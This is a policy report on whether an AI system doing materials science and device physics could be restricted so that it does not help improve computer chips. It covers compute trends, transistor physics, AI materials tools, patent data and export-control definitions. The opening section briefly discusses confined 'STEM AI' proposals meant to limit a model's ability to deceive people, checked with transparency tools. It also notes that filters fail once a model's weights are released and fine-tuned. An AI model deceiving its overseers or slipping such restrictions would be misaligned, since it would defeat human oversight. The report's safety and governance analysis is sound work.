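# Can an AI for materials and device physics be kept from improving computer chips?

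## The proposal and the physics behind it

Materials science studies how the composition and structure of a substance determine its properties. Device physics uses those properties to explain how components such as solar cells, sensors and transistors behave. Researchers in both fields now use AI systems to predict how materials will behave, propose new ones and plan experiments. Some of their findings help chipmakers, and because AI developers train and run their models on chips, those findings also help AI. Could a developer let an AI system work in both fields and still keep it from contributing to chips?

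In this report, a compute-relevant result is a finding, dataset, design or method that helps someone make chips that compute faster, more cheaply or with less energy.

The people who build AI for materials currently mostly want it to help improve computer chips. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026, where robots would make and measure hundreds of materials a day. The announcement, *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), lists batteries, solar cells and more efficient computer chips together as things that new materials could bring. *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (Dina, 2026) reports that the British materials company CuspAI has also signed up Samsung, which makes chips. A restriction would take away something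 these developers' partners hope for.

### Why anyone would want this

Some AI safety researchers think an AI confined to scientific problems would be safer than a general one. But its discoveries could still lead to better chips, which would give every developer more computing power for the same money, including those building general AI. The confined AI would then speed up development of the kind of AI it was meant to replace.

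Evan Hubinger described an early version of the idea, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The developer trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and uses transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings) to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. A model that has never learned how people behave should be worse at deceiving them. Hubinger warned that technology from a STEM AI might make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to do what people want, and that the STEM AI could not help with alignment because its safety depends on its not reasoning about humans or about how to align AIs with them. Hubinger's examples of STEM problems were protein folding and nanotechnology, but better chips would contribute more directly to building advanced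 AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting frontier AI development, returned to the idea five years later. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) describes a weak AI that extracts bare facts from research papers and a second AI that learns only from those facts, because the papers themselves reveal a good deal about the people who wrote them. MIRI considers even this extremely dangerous and would rather nobody tried it. Its list of subjects that would make an AI dangerous sooner includes programming, AI research, psychology and game theory, but it permits physics. Permitting physics makes sense if the worry is what the science AI itself might do, but it doesn't address what other people might do with the AI's discoveries. Keeping the AI from working on chips addresses only this second worry.

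The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. The long-run figure is similar. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in compute per dollar at roughly 1.5 times a year for six decades, and the growth in spending on AI hardware at 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Together, these rates imply that the amount of compute bought grows 3.75 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for a little under a third of that growth and spending accounts for the rest. The chips' share also includes the effects of circuit design, manufacturing and sellers' profit margins, so the part that a materials discovery could influence is smaller, though its size cannot be calculated from these figures.

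Compute also affects the other main source of progress, better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains in its estimate, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on how much compute is used. Stronger AI can in turn do chip research, creating what Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call the chip technology feedback loop in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think it about 65% likely that this loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside human bottlenecks such as regulation.

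Cheaper computing would also make it harder to limit AI by limiting chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If Epoch AI's trend continued, the price of that much computing power would halve every 1.7 years. The treaty would exempt safe, application-specific AI, and a materials model might well qualify.

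Software progress is a serious reason to doubt that a chip boundary would achieve much. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research before chip research. Software improvements also take effect sooner, because training a new model takes about three months, while new chip technology needs many months to reach factories and fill data centres. They give even odds that software alone could sustain accelerating progress. If it can, a restriction on materials research would come too late to matter. If software gains run out first, chips would become the next constraint, and the restriction could then slow progress.

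### The physics

Electrons in a solid can have energies only within certain ranges, called bands. In a semiconductor or an insulator at low temperature, electrons fill the lower bands completely and leave the next one empty. The band gap is the energy difference between the highest filled band and the lowest empty one, measured in electronvolts (eV). A full band carries no current, so the material conducts only when some electrons cross the gap. Each electron that crosses leaves a hole, which moves like a positive charge. Electrons and holes that are free to move are called carriers.

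Metals have no band gap. Silicon has a gap of 1.1 eV, and silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of glass, has one of about 9 eV. A photon with enough energy can lift an electron across the gap, which is how a solar cell starts to produce current. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) gives about 1.34 eV as the best gap for a cell with a single absorber. A wider gap lets more of the sunlight through unused, and a narrower one turns more of it into heat.

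Pure silicon has very few charge carriers at room temperature. Manufacturers add carriers by doping, which replaces a small fraction of the silicon atoms with atoms of another element. Phosphorus has one more outer electron than silicon and contributes a free electron, while boron has one fewer and contributes a hole. Replacing one in every million silicon atoms with phosphorus multiplies the number of free electrons by several million.

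Carrier mobility, written μ, is the speed a carrier reaches per unit of electric field. It is high when carriers have a low effective mass, meaning they respond to the field as if they weighed little, and when they seldom scatter off impurities or vibrating atoms. Conductivity is the product of the number of carriers per unit volume, the charge on each and the mobility, so a material can conduct badly because it has too few carriers or because they have low mobility.

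An insulator blocks current but lets an electric field act through it. Its dielectric constant, κ, measures how many times as much charge two metal plates store at a given voltage with the insulator between them as with a vacuum. For plates of area A a distance d apart, the capacitance is C = κε₀A/d, where ε₀ is a constant of nature.

A transistor puts all of this together. It is a switch, and the largest AI chips hold more than a hundred billion of them. Two terminals, the source and the drain, sit at either end of a short strip of semiconductor, the channel. Above the channel lies the gate insulator, and above that the gate. In the common type that runs on electrons, a positive voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel and current flows. Without the voltage, almost none does. For a small drain voltage the current is roughly

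I ≈ (W/L) · μ · C · (V_gate − V_threshold) · V_drain

where W and L are the channel's width and length, C is the capacitance of the gate insulator per unit area, and V_threshold is the gate voltage at which the channel starts to conduct. A larger current switches the next transistor sooner. A materials scientist can therefore help by finding a channel with higher mobility or a gate insulator with higher capacitance.

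For decades chipmakers raised the capacitance by thinning the insulator, which was silicon dioxide. But when the layer is only about a nanometre thick, electrons tunnel through it and waste power. The solution was a material with a higher dielectric constant (κ). Silicon dioxide has a κ of 3.9 and hafnium oxide has a κ of about 20, so five nanometres of hafnium oxide give the same capacitance as one nanometre of silicon dioxide, and far fewer electrons get through. The insulator also needs a wide band gap to block electrons, but materials with a high κ tend to have narrower gaps, which makes suitable ones harder to find.

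Metal wiring, mostly copper, connects the transistors. A signal's delay along a wire grows with the wire's resistance and its capacitance to neighbouring wires. As wires get narrower, their resistance rises faster than the smaller cross-section alone would explain, because electrons scatter off the surfaces and the boundaries between crystal grains. Chipmakers are therefore interested in metals whose resistance rises less from this scattering than copper's does. They also want an insulator with a low κ between the wires, whereas under the gate they want a high κ.

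### Three kinds of system

An atomistic model is a neural network that takes the types and positions of a set of atoms and predicts their energy and the forces on them. It is trained on quantum-mechanical calculations, usually density-functional theory (DFT), and reproduces their results with a small fraction of the computation. The force on an atom is the negative derivative of the energy with respect to the atom's position (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026, *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*). A simulation uses the forces to move every atom a tiny step, recomputes the forces with the model, and repeats. A universal atomistic model is trained on many classes of material and works on most of the periodic table. Tuga-FF, which Pires and colleagues use, is a current example.

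Such a model can help to show whether a crystal is stable, how atoms diffuse through it and how it conducts heat. It does not represent electrons, so it does not by itself give a band gap or a mobility. The forces it returns do not show what the material will be used for. The training data are not specific to one use either. One common source is the Materials Project, an open database of computed properties that Berkeley Lab (2023) recommended to people looking for lighter alloys, better solar cells or faster transistors.

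Generators of candidate materials return crystal structures, which specify the atoms, their positions and the shape of the repeating cell. The best known is Microsoft's MatterGen. Like an image generator, it starts from noise, and *GEM-x* (2026) describes it as cleaning up the atom types, positions and cell together. Users can request materials with a particular property. In *MatMind* (2026), a request for band gaps above 5 eV produced wide-gap insulators such as LiTmF₄ and BaLi₂Cl₄. To add another target property, a developer needs only computed values of it for training. The dielectric constant would be easy to add because the Alexandria database, which Pires and colleagues built, already holds about 360,000 computed dielectric tensors. A generator trained that way would be a tool for finding gate insulators, even if nobody described it as one.

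A proposed crystal needs much more work before it can be used in a chip. Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of inorganic materials*, note that current generative models can propose only perfect, undoped crystals, but a transistor channel depends on doping. When researchers made TaCr₂O₆, one of MatterGen's proposals, they got a disordered version, though its measured stiffness was within 20% of the prediction.

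Language-model agents plan and interpret research and return text. Pires and colleagues connected Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, to their database, a generator, Tuga-FF, models that predict properties, and a table of 17.4 billion chemical reactions. They asked it for a solar absorber that nobody had tried in a cell. In 4 minutes and 20 seconds, it made 45 tool calls, chose Sr₂ZnP₂ and wrote a synthesis plan that specified even the crucible. Its database query asked for a band gap between 1 and 2 eV and light electrons and holes. Fast transistors also need light carriers, so a search for channel materials could begin with much the same query.

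The same experiment suggests that an agent's results depend on what it has access to. Without the reaction table and its accompanying written procedures, the agent still found a plausible candidate but gave no energies for any synthesis route. With web search alone, it proposed a compound already discussed in the literature. Each result comes from a single run, so these findings are only illustrative. Pires and colleagues also note that a frontier coding agent with access to a computing cluster can already write and run DFT calculations by itself, which limits what a developer gains by removing specialised tools.

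### Where a restriction can go

A developer who wants to keep compute-relevant results out of circulation can act in four places:

- What the model learns. The developer leaves chip-related material out of the training data.
- What it keeps. The developer trains the model on everything and afterwards tries to remove what it knows about chips.
- What it releases. An output filter checks each result after the system has produced it and before anyone receives it.
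- Whom and what it serves. The provider approves particular users and projects and turns the others away.

Restrictions on learning and on service usually rely on a domain boundary, a rule set in advance about which subjects or tasks the system may learn or work on. Any of the four can fail through over-blocking, which withholds results that have no bearing on chips, or through leakage, which lets compute-relevant results through.

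Where a restriction can work depends on the kind of system. A filter can check an agent's synthesis plan for a stated purpose, but if the output is a list of forces, it can check only which atoms are involved. If the developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can run it without the filter or approval, and only the restrictions on what it learned and kept remain. Those may not last long, because users can fine-tune a universal atomistic model by training it further on a small, specialised dataset. Creed and colleagues report that very little data is often enough to make such a model accurate on materials that its original training hardly covered.

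## What chips share with solar cells, batteries, catalysts and sensors

A rule that keeps an AI system away from chips also keeps it away from whatever chips have in common with other technologies. This section examines that overlap in four layers of knowledge: physical laws and calculation methods, material properties, manufacturing steps, and complete devices. The overlap is total for physical laws and much smaller for complete devices.

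### Four layers of knowledge

The same physical laws and calculation methods apply to every use of a material. A researcher who computes a band gap with density-functional theory solves the same equations for a solar absorber as for a transistor channel, usually with the same software. An AI barred from using these laws and methods could not do any materials science.

A material's properties are the same whatever it is used for. Gallium arsenide has a band gap of about 1.4 eV whether it is in a satellite's solar panel or a phone's radio transistor. But people look for different values for different uses. A solar researcher wants a gap near 1.34 eV, while someone looking for a gate insulator wants one several times wider. We can therefore tell more about a search's purpose from the value it targets than from the property it targets.

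Chips and solar cells are made with similar kinds of steps, but the details overlap much less. Factories for both deposit thin films, dope silicon and heat it. But a chip goes through hundreds of steps on the same wafer, and each has to leave the results of earlier ones intact. Process integration means making a new material or step work within that full sequence at acceptable yield. One of Intel's solutions to an integration problem, for example, is of little use to anyone making solar cells. When Intel replaced silicon dioxide with a hafnium-based insulator, it also wanted metal gates, but a later high-temperature step could have driven the metal into the insulator. According to Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008), Intel deposited the insulator first and the metal last, with a temporary layer holding the gate's place in between.

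Complete devices have the least in common. A processor's circuit layout does not help anyone build a battery or a catalyst. Some sensors are an exception because they are chips themselves. The image sensor in a phone camera combines light-sensitive diodes with the same type of transistor circuitry that processors use.

### Which properties matter for which uses

Four properties in the table below need defining. Thermal conductivity measures how easily heat flows through a material. Defect energies describe how much energy it takes to create a flaw in a crystal and how strongly the flaw holds electrons. An ion migration barrier is the energy an ion needs to hop from one site to the next. Surface reaction energies describe how strongly molecules bind to a surface and how easily they react there.

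| Property | Logic and memory chips | Solar cells | Batteries | Catalysts | Sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Band gap | Affects leakage through the channel and the gate insulator | Determines which light the cell absorbs | A wide gap stops electrons from crossing a solid electrolyte | Determines which light drives a photocatalyst; otherwise minor | Determines which wavelengths a light detector responds to |
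| Carrier mobility | Raises transistor current | Helps carriers reach the contacts | Affects how well electrodes conduct | Matters when the reaction needs a current or light | Affects speed and signal strength |
| Dielectric constant | High under the gate and in memory capacitors, low between wires | A high value weakens the pull of charged defects | A high value helps a liquid electrolyte dissolve salts | Usually minor | Humidity changes it in some sensor films |
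| Thermal conductivity | Carries heat away from transistors | Minor, though cooler cells work better | Helps prevent overheating | Evens out hot spots | A low value helps heat-based infrared detectors |
| Defect energies | Defects trap charge and let current leak | Defects destroy carriers | Vacant sites let ions move | Missing atoms can be the reactive sites | Defects add noise, but some gas sensors need them |
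| Ion migration barriers | High around copper wiring, low in some memory cells | High values keep the layers stable | Low values allow fast charging | Low values help some oxides supply oxygen | Low values let some oxygen sensors work |
| Surface reaction energies | Control film deposition and etching | Control film deposition | Control unwanted reactions at the electrodes | Control the speed and the products | Determine which gases a sensor detects |

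Almost every property matters for almost every use, so a ban on computing any one property would hamper research in several fields at once. Different uses often need opposite values of the same property, but data computed for one use can still help another. Someone looking for a battery electrolyte wants ions to move easily and will discard materials that block them. Some of those discarded materials might be good at keeping copper from spreading out of a chip's wires, and a complete dataset from battery research would include them too.

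### Defect energies

No crystal is perfect. An atom may be missing, an extra one may be squeezed in between the regular sites, or a foreign atom may have taken a regular atom's place. If creating such a defect takes an energy E_f, then a crystal in equilibrium at temperature T contains roughly

n ≈ N · exp(−E_f / kT)

defects per unit volume, where N is the number of places where the defect could form and k is Boltzmann's constant. Because the dependence is exponential, modest differences in energy matter a great deal. At 1,000 kelvin, raising E_f from 1 to 2 eV cuts the number of defects by a factor of about 100,000.

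The harm a defect does depends mostly on a second energy, the level at which it holds an electron. A perfect semiconductor has no levels inside its band gap, but a defect can create one. In a solar cell, levels near the middle of the gap do the most harm. A defect with such a level captures an electron freed by light and then a hole. The two cancel out, and their energy turns into heat before either reaches a contact. With typical values for silicon, 10¹² of these defects per cubic centimetre let an electron travel about half a millimetre, several times the thickness of the wafer. At 10¹⁴, or one defect for every 500 million atoms, the distance falls to about a twentieth of a millimetre, and many electrons never reach a contact.

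In a transistor, defects in the gate insulator are a particular problem. They capture electrons from the channel and hold them. The trapped charge counteracts the gate, so the transistor needs a higher voltage to switch on. The shift in the threshold voltage is

ΔV_threshold = Q / C

where Q is the trapped charge per unit area and C is the same capacitance as in the formula for the transistor's current. Take an insulator with the same capacitance as one nanometre of silicon dioxide. One trapped electron in every square of 10 by 10 nanometres shifts the threshold by about 0.05 volts, a lot for a chip that runs on less than one volt. John Suehle of the US standards agency NIST told Physics Today that people had long doubted insulators with a high dielectric constant would ever be commercial, because charge trapped in their defects made transistors drift over time.

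The defect calculation is the same for solar cells and chips. A researcher models a block of perhaps a few hundred atoms, removes or replaces one, and compares the total energy with that of the perfect crystal. An atomistic model can speed up part of this work by predicting how the neighbouring atoms shift, but it cannot give the defect's energy level inside the band gap. Software that automates the procedure for solar absorbers will also work for gate insulators. The results are easier to separate by application than the method is. The defect energies of a new solar absorber don't help with hafnium oxide, and they matter for chips only if the absorber might also make a good transistor channel.

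### Surface reactions

A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being consumed. Molecules bind to its surface, react there and leave. Molecules that bind too weakly drift off before reacting, and those that bind too strongly stay and block the surface. Chemists therefore calculate how strongly each molecule binds and the energy barrier E_a for each step. The rate of a step is proportional to exp(−E_a / kT), so at 300 °C, lowering the barrier by 0.2 eV makes the step almost sixty times faster.

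Atomic layer deposition, which chipmakers use to make gate insulators, grows a film through a similar series of reactions. To make hafnium oxide, a machine first lets in a gas such as hafnium chloride, which reacts with pairs of oxygen and hydrogen atoms on the surface. The reaction stops once the gas has used up all the pairs it can reach. The machine then flushes out the leftover gas and lets in water vapour, which replaces the remaining chlorine with new pairs of oxygen and hydrogen, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle adds at most about a tenth of a nanometre, so engineers control the thickness by counting cycles. The film also coats even deep, narrow holes uniformly.

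A chemist choosing a gas for this process and one designing a catalyst both calculate binding energies and barriers, but they want different outcomes. A catalyst has to release its product and return to its original state, while a growing film has to keep the metal and release only the waste. An AI system that predicts how molecules behave on oxide surfaces could help with either task.

Manufacturers deposit a chip's copper wiring by electroplating, in which copper ions in a solution pick up electrons at a surface and become metal. Lithium ions do the same inside a lithium-metal battery while it charges.

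### Three historical crossings

Bell Labs invented both the transistor and the silicon solar cell. In 1940 Russell Ohl, a researcher there, shone light on a cracked piece of silicon and found that it produced electricity. The American Physical Society's *April 25, 1954* (2009) explains that the crack marked a p-n junction, a boundary between regions with different impurities. P-n junctions later became the basis of both solar cells and an important type of transistor.

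In the early 1950s the chemist Calvin Fuller and the physicist Gerald Pearson were studying how impurities change silicon. Pearson had also made the first useful silicon field-effect transistor (Hecht, 2021, *Gerald Pearson*). Their colleague Daryl Chapin needed a power source for remote telephone equipment and was getting poor results with selenium cells. Pearson tried one of Fuller's samples under a lamp, measured a surprisingly large current, and told Chapin to switch to silicon. Their first junctions moved deeper into the silicon because they contained lithium, which migrates even at room temperature. Arsenic and boron solved that problem, and in April 1954 Bell Labs presented a cell that converted 6% of the energy in sunlight. A June 1954 report, reprinted in Scientific American's *Celebrating the birth of the solar cell*, called the cell "an outgrowth of transistor research".

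Within a year, the method used to make the cell had also improved transistors. Fuller had made the junction by exposing hot silicon to a gas containing boron, which spread into the surface to a depth he could control to within a micrometre. The Computer History Museum's *1954* describes how Charles Lee used the same technique later that year to make transistors that worked at up to 170 MHz, ten times the frequency of earlier ones. In March 1955 Morris Tanenbaum made silicon versions from wafers that Fuller had prepared. A rule allowing solar research but not transistor research would have had to divide one chemist's work. However, Fuller had been developing the technique for semiconductors in general since 1952, so its use in transistors was hardly an accidental spillover from solar energy.

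Atomic layer deposition took much longer to reach chips. Soviet chemists discovered the principle in the 1960s, but the version that chipmakers adopted came from Finland. *A Short History of Atomic Layer Deposition* (Puurunen, 2014) gives the history from the point of view of that version's inventor, Tuomo Suntola, who was looking for a way to make flat displays for medical instruments. In 1974 Suntola grew the first films of zinc sulfide, the light-emitting material in the displays. The first large displays were installed at Helsinki airport in 1983. Suntola presented the process to the semiconductor community at a Boston conference in 1994, and in 1999 the Dutch equipment maker ASM bought his company, Microchemistry.

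Intel's *Sixteen Eco-Friendly, Faster and 'Cooler' Chips* (2007) announced the first processors with hafnium-based gate insulators, 33 years after Suntola's first films in 1974. Intel made the insulator by atomic layer deposition, according to Semiconductor Digest. Suntola thought from the beginning that the process had great potential for making semiconductors, but believes that competitors left the patent alone because they considered the process too slow and complicated to be practical. A reviewer who relied on expert opinion at the time would probably have let the process through.

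Research on solar cells and catalysts also contributed to atomic layer deposition. The oil company Neste set up Microchemistry in 1987 to develop solar panels, and Suntola added catalysts to the programme. The small reactor Microchemistry designed for solar research became the first commercial machine for atomic layer deposition, and the company's next model could process silicon wafers. The catalyst project brought in the company's first chemists and, according to Puurunen, had a major impact on the understanding of the surface reactions in the process. The staff took that knowledge with them to ASM. Memory manufacturers now also use atomic layer deposition to coat the capacitors that store data. The connection between catalysts and chips is looser than the other two, because Puurunen does not trace any particular chip or film back to the catalyst research.

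### How patent offices separate solar cells from chips

Patent offices sort semiconductor inventions mainly by device. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) maintains the international system of codes. WIPO's *H01L* (2024) placed transistors and light-sensitive devices in two groups of the same subclass. WIPO split them up in January 2025. Its *H10D* (2025) now covers transistors and most integrated circuits, with memory in a separate subclass, and its *H10F* (2025) covers solar cells.

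Solar cells still share a patent subclass with photodetectors and image sensors. The same junction could supply power or detect light, and the classification distinguishes the devices by purpose. USPTO's *CPC* (2025) defines a solar cell as a device that turns light into direct current to supply electrical energy, not to detect light.

The separation is much weaker for materials. The subclass for transistors and the one for solar cells list the same four families:

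- selenium and tellurium
- silicon and its neighbours in Group IV of the periodic table
- compounds such as gallium arsenide
- compounds such as zinc oxide and cadmium sulfide

Only the solar subclass has an entry for copper indium selenide and its relatives. In both subclasses, examiners are instructed to ignore dopants when deciding which family a material belongs to.

Patent classes don't fully separate manufacturing processes by device either. WIPO's *H01L* (2025) kept a common group for manufacturing processes after the devices had moved out. The more detailed system that the US and European patent offices share (CPC) now has a subclass for processes that apply to semiconductor devices generally. USPTO's *CPC Definition* (2026) puts a process in a particular device's subclass only if it is specific to that device. A developer could therefore use patent codes to recognise a transistor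 or a solar panel, but the codes would help far less with a new semiconductor or a better way to deposit a film.

Scientific papers do not have these codes. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, groups papers that often cite each other and estimates what percentage of each group concerns chip design and manufacturing. In ETO's *Hot topics in chip design and fabrication research*, 28 of 517 large, fast-growing groups had enough chip research to count as chip-related. A percentage suits research that chips share with other fields better than a yes-or-no label, but it describes the whole group rather than any individual paper.

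### What patent citations show

Economists use patents' citations of earlier patents to estimate how knowledge moves between fields. *Knowledge spillovers from renewable energy technologies* (Noailly and Shestalova, 2013) is the most relevant study. It collected 156,312 European patent applications on energy technologies from 1978 to 2006 and examined which later patents cited them.

Solar patents received 62% of their citations from other solar patents, and most of the rest came from patents outside power generation. Semiconductor patents made up 13% of those outside citations, or about 5% of all citations to solar patents. Battery patents received 59% of their citations from other battery patents, and semiconductor patents made up only 2% of the outside citations, or less than 1% of the total. After adjusting for patent age, the average solar patent received 19% more citations from outside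 power generation than the average fossil-fuel patent.

The 5% is not the share of solar research that helps chips. The solar category includes solar water heaters and other devices that use the sun's heat, which probably explains why it is cited nearly as often in civil engineering and heating equipment as in semiconductors. Counting only photovoltaics would raise the semiconductor share. But the semiconductor category corresponds to the old H01L subclass, which also contained LEDs, light detectors and solar cells, so some of its citations have nothing to do with computing.

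Solar research also draws on other fields. A companion study by Noailly and Shestalova, *On which technologies do renewable energy innovations build on?* (2013), examined which earlier patents the energy patents cited. Of the solar patents with any citations, 84% cited at least one other solar patent and 55% cited at least one patent from outside power generation. For batteries the figures were 80% and 71%. Nemet's *Inter-technology knowledge spillovers for energy technologies* (2012) studied US patents granted from 1976 to 2006 and found that energy patents drawing on outside knowledge later received more citations. This is a correlation, but it suggests that cutting energy research off from neighbouring fields could prevent some of its most influential inventions.

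Citations miss many of the ways knowledge spreads. Noailly and Shestalova left out citations between patents with the same owner, so they would not have counted a Bell Labs transistor patent's citation of a Bell Labs solar patent. Many companies keep their methods secret, as Suntola's employers did with much of their know-how. Knowledge also spreads through equipment. Huenteler and colleagues point out in *Technology Life Cycles in the Energy Sector* that most energy innovations arrive in machinery or fuels from other industries. Similarly, a chipmaker that buys a deposition machine need not cite the solar research behind it.

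Other citations reflect no transfer of knowledge. Patent examiners add many of them, and the inventors may never have seen the cited patents. Noailly and Shestalova mention an estimate that examiners added 63% of the citations in a sample of US patents from 2001 to 2003. The data are also old. Even in the journal version of *Knowledge spillovers from renewable energy technologies* (2017), they stop at 2006, before chips with hafnium-based gates reached the market.

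A count of citations also doesn't measure how much an idea mattered. *Technology Spillovers in Solar Photovoltaics*, a conference paper, criticizes earlier research for this and instead uses published literature and interviews to identify 34 major discoveries that made solar power cheaper. Doing the same for chips would mean listing the advances that made them faster or cheaper and tracing each one back to its origins. Atomic layer deposition would be on that list, even if very few other discoveries from display, solar or catalyst research were.

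## Deciding which results count as compute-relevant

The word "helps" in the definition of a compute-relevant result is too vague to enforce. It could be read loosely enough to include quantum mechanics, since nobody could design a modern transistor without it, or strictly enough to exclude almost everything a materials scientist does, because a new material doesn't improve a chip until it has been integrated into the manufacturing process. Rule-writers need a test that two reviewers would apply in the same way.

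Export-control officials have worked on a similar problem for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods and know-how with both civil and military uses need an export licence. Some of its definitions are useful here, though its purpose is different.

### Four possible tests

A rule could look at a result's subject, its intended use, a number it reports, or what it adds to a chipmaker's abilities.

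| Test | A result is compute-relevant if... | A case it gets right | A case it gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | it describes the design, materials or manufacture of logic or memory chips | Flags a recipe for etching transistor channels | Misses a better way to dope silicon in a paper about solar cells |
| Intended use | the person or project that asked for it meant to improve such chips | Passes gallium arsenide data for a satellite's solar panels | Misses a fast transistor material that turns up in a search for solar absorbers |
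| Threshold | it reports an insulator with a dielectric constant above 15 and a band gap above 5 eV | Flags hafnium oxide | Flags a tougher zirconium oxide for dental crowns |
| Added contribution | it lets a chipmaker reach a speed, cost or energy use that was out of reach before; only the part that makes the difference counts | Passes general software for calculating defect energies | Misses a dataset that only shortens the search for gate insulators |

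The subject test is the easiest to apply, because a reviewer can often decide from the title and abstract. It fails when knowledge moves between fields, as Fuller's doping method did within a year. It also blocks too much. It would block a study of how cosmic rays corrupt memory chips in satellites, even though the study may do nothing to make those chips faster or cheaper.

A threshold is attractive for automatic filters because a program can check a number without understanding the research. But the number describes the material, not the purpose of the research. Zirconium oxide has nearly the same dielectric constant and band gap as hafnium oxide, so a filter could flag a study of its strength for dental use. The threshold in the table would also miss every low-κ insulator used between wires. A rule-writer would need a separate threshold for each function a material can serve in a chip.

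Thresholds also go out of date. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that the US definition of an advanced memory chip used to depend on a manufacturing process of 18 nanometres or less. The current version, in BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, covers working-memory (DRAM) chips with cells smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections through each piece of silicon. Sales policy changes too. The law firm Pillsbury describes a January 2026 rule under which officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 on a measure of processing performance and moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from memory. These thresholds apply to finished chips, which people can measure, but a material that an AI system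 has just proposed has only predicted values, and an ordinary prediction error could put it on the wrong side of a threshold.

### Judging a result by its purpose

US export law extends controls on a product to components and software "specially designed" for it, a term defined partly by purpose. A component is not "specially designed" if its developers knew it would also be used in uncontrolled products, or if they had no particular product in mind. BIS allows this exception only if they can show this with documents from the time of development, such as contracts, marketing plans or patent applications.

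An AI developer could easily keep such documents by logging every request and tool call, but a log records only the purpose that the user gave. A search for transistor channels can look much like the solar-absorber query that Pires and colleagues' agent ran. Even if the user states their purpose honestly, the log can't show what others will later do with the answer.

Researchers often compute the properties of a whole family of crystals before they have any use in mind. If a developer copied BIS's default and treated every request without a documented purpose as chip research, much of this exploratory work would stop.

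### "Required" technology

The added-contribution test is much more developed in law. BIS controls technology "required" to develop or produce a listed product, and it defines "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance.

BIS explains the definition with an example. Product X needs a licence if it operates at 400 MHz or more. With technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can make versions that reach 399 MHz at most. With A, B, C, D and E together, it can make versions that reach 400 MHz or more. If P is the highest speed that a set of technologies allows, then

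P(A, B, C) = 399 MHz < 400 MHz ≤ P(A, B, C, D, E)

Only D and E are "required". The manufacturer may need A, B and C just as much, but it can already make the uncontrolled product with them, so they do not account for the difference between that product and the controlled one. For a processor, the methods for purifying silicon and depositing films would resemble A, B and C, while Intel's technique of depositing the metal gate last would resemble D.

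Most real cases are less tidy than the example. Suppose five techniques each add 80 MHz and a manufacturer needs all five to reach 400 MHz. None has a better claim than the others to be peculiarly responsible, but the techniques already used in slower products would be exempt and the newest would be "required". Which techniques are required therefore depends on the order in which they were introduced. Anyone applying this test to an AI system needs a dated record of what chipmakers can already do, and somebody must keep it current.

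BIS once proposed defining "peculiarly responsible" to cover anything used to develop or produce a controlled item, unless one of several exceptions applied. Twelve commenters objected that the definition was confusing and greatly expanded the controls. BIS (2016) agreed, dropped the definition, and revised the 400 MHz example instead. A developer who starts from "anything used in chipmaking" and then adds exceptions should expect the same problem.

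In another example, a company makes a switch for civil aircraft and later modifies it for military aircraft. The technology common to both switches keeps its civil classification, and only what the company added or changed for the military version gets a stricter one. A reviewer could treat a solar deposition process the same way, leaving the process itself unrestricted and restricting only the changes that make it suitable for transistor gates.

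The other example is a garage door opener, which sends a coded radio signal and could in principle set off a bomb. BIS does not treat it as specially designed for detonation, because its range is short and its coding is simple. An item's properties must have a "direct and proximate causal relationship that is central or special" to the controlled function. By that standard, a universal atomistic model would not be compute-relevant just because chip researchers could use it.

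### Dual uses and basic research

Two further rules apply to D and E once someone has identified them. The first is in the General Technology Note of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015), the control list shared by some forty countries. It keeps required technology under control "even when applicable to any uncontrolled item", so D and E still need a licence if they also improve solar cells. Global Affairs Canada's *A Guide to Canada's Export Control List* (2024) uses the same wording. The American version, in BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes*, is narrower and mentions only other products "controlled at a lower level".

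The second rule exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts rather than to achieve a specific practical aim.

These rules conflict when applied to a science AI. Suppose the system finds an unusually good conductor while working on sensors. Under the General Technology Note, the finding stays controlled if it is required for a controlled chip, even though it is also useful for sensors. But if the system finds the same conductor while computing the properties of 100,000 crystals with no application in mind, the exemption for basic research could release it, even though it is just as useful to a chipmaker. AI makes this conflict more common because a system can survey many materials without anyone choosing an application.

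The US version of the note has no separate exemption for basic research. Instead, under BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, results fall outside the regulations if the researchers are free to publish them and intend to do so. This exclusion covers engineering as well as science. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) removed the words "basic" and "applied" from the definition of fundamental research because they did not affect the outcome. BIS confirms that the exclusion applies even to joint research with organisations on the Entity List, which names parties that face special licence requirements.

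A developer that withholds chip discoveries to be careful could take on legal duties that it would avoid by publishing them. Export law does not apply to a published discovery that came from fundamental research, but if the developer keeps the discovery restricted, it can become subject to the regulations, and sending it abroad may then need a licence.

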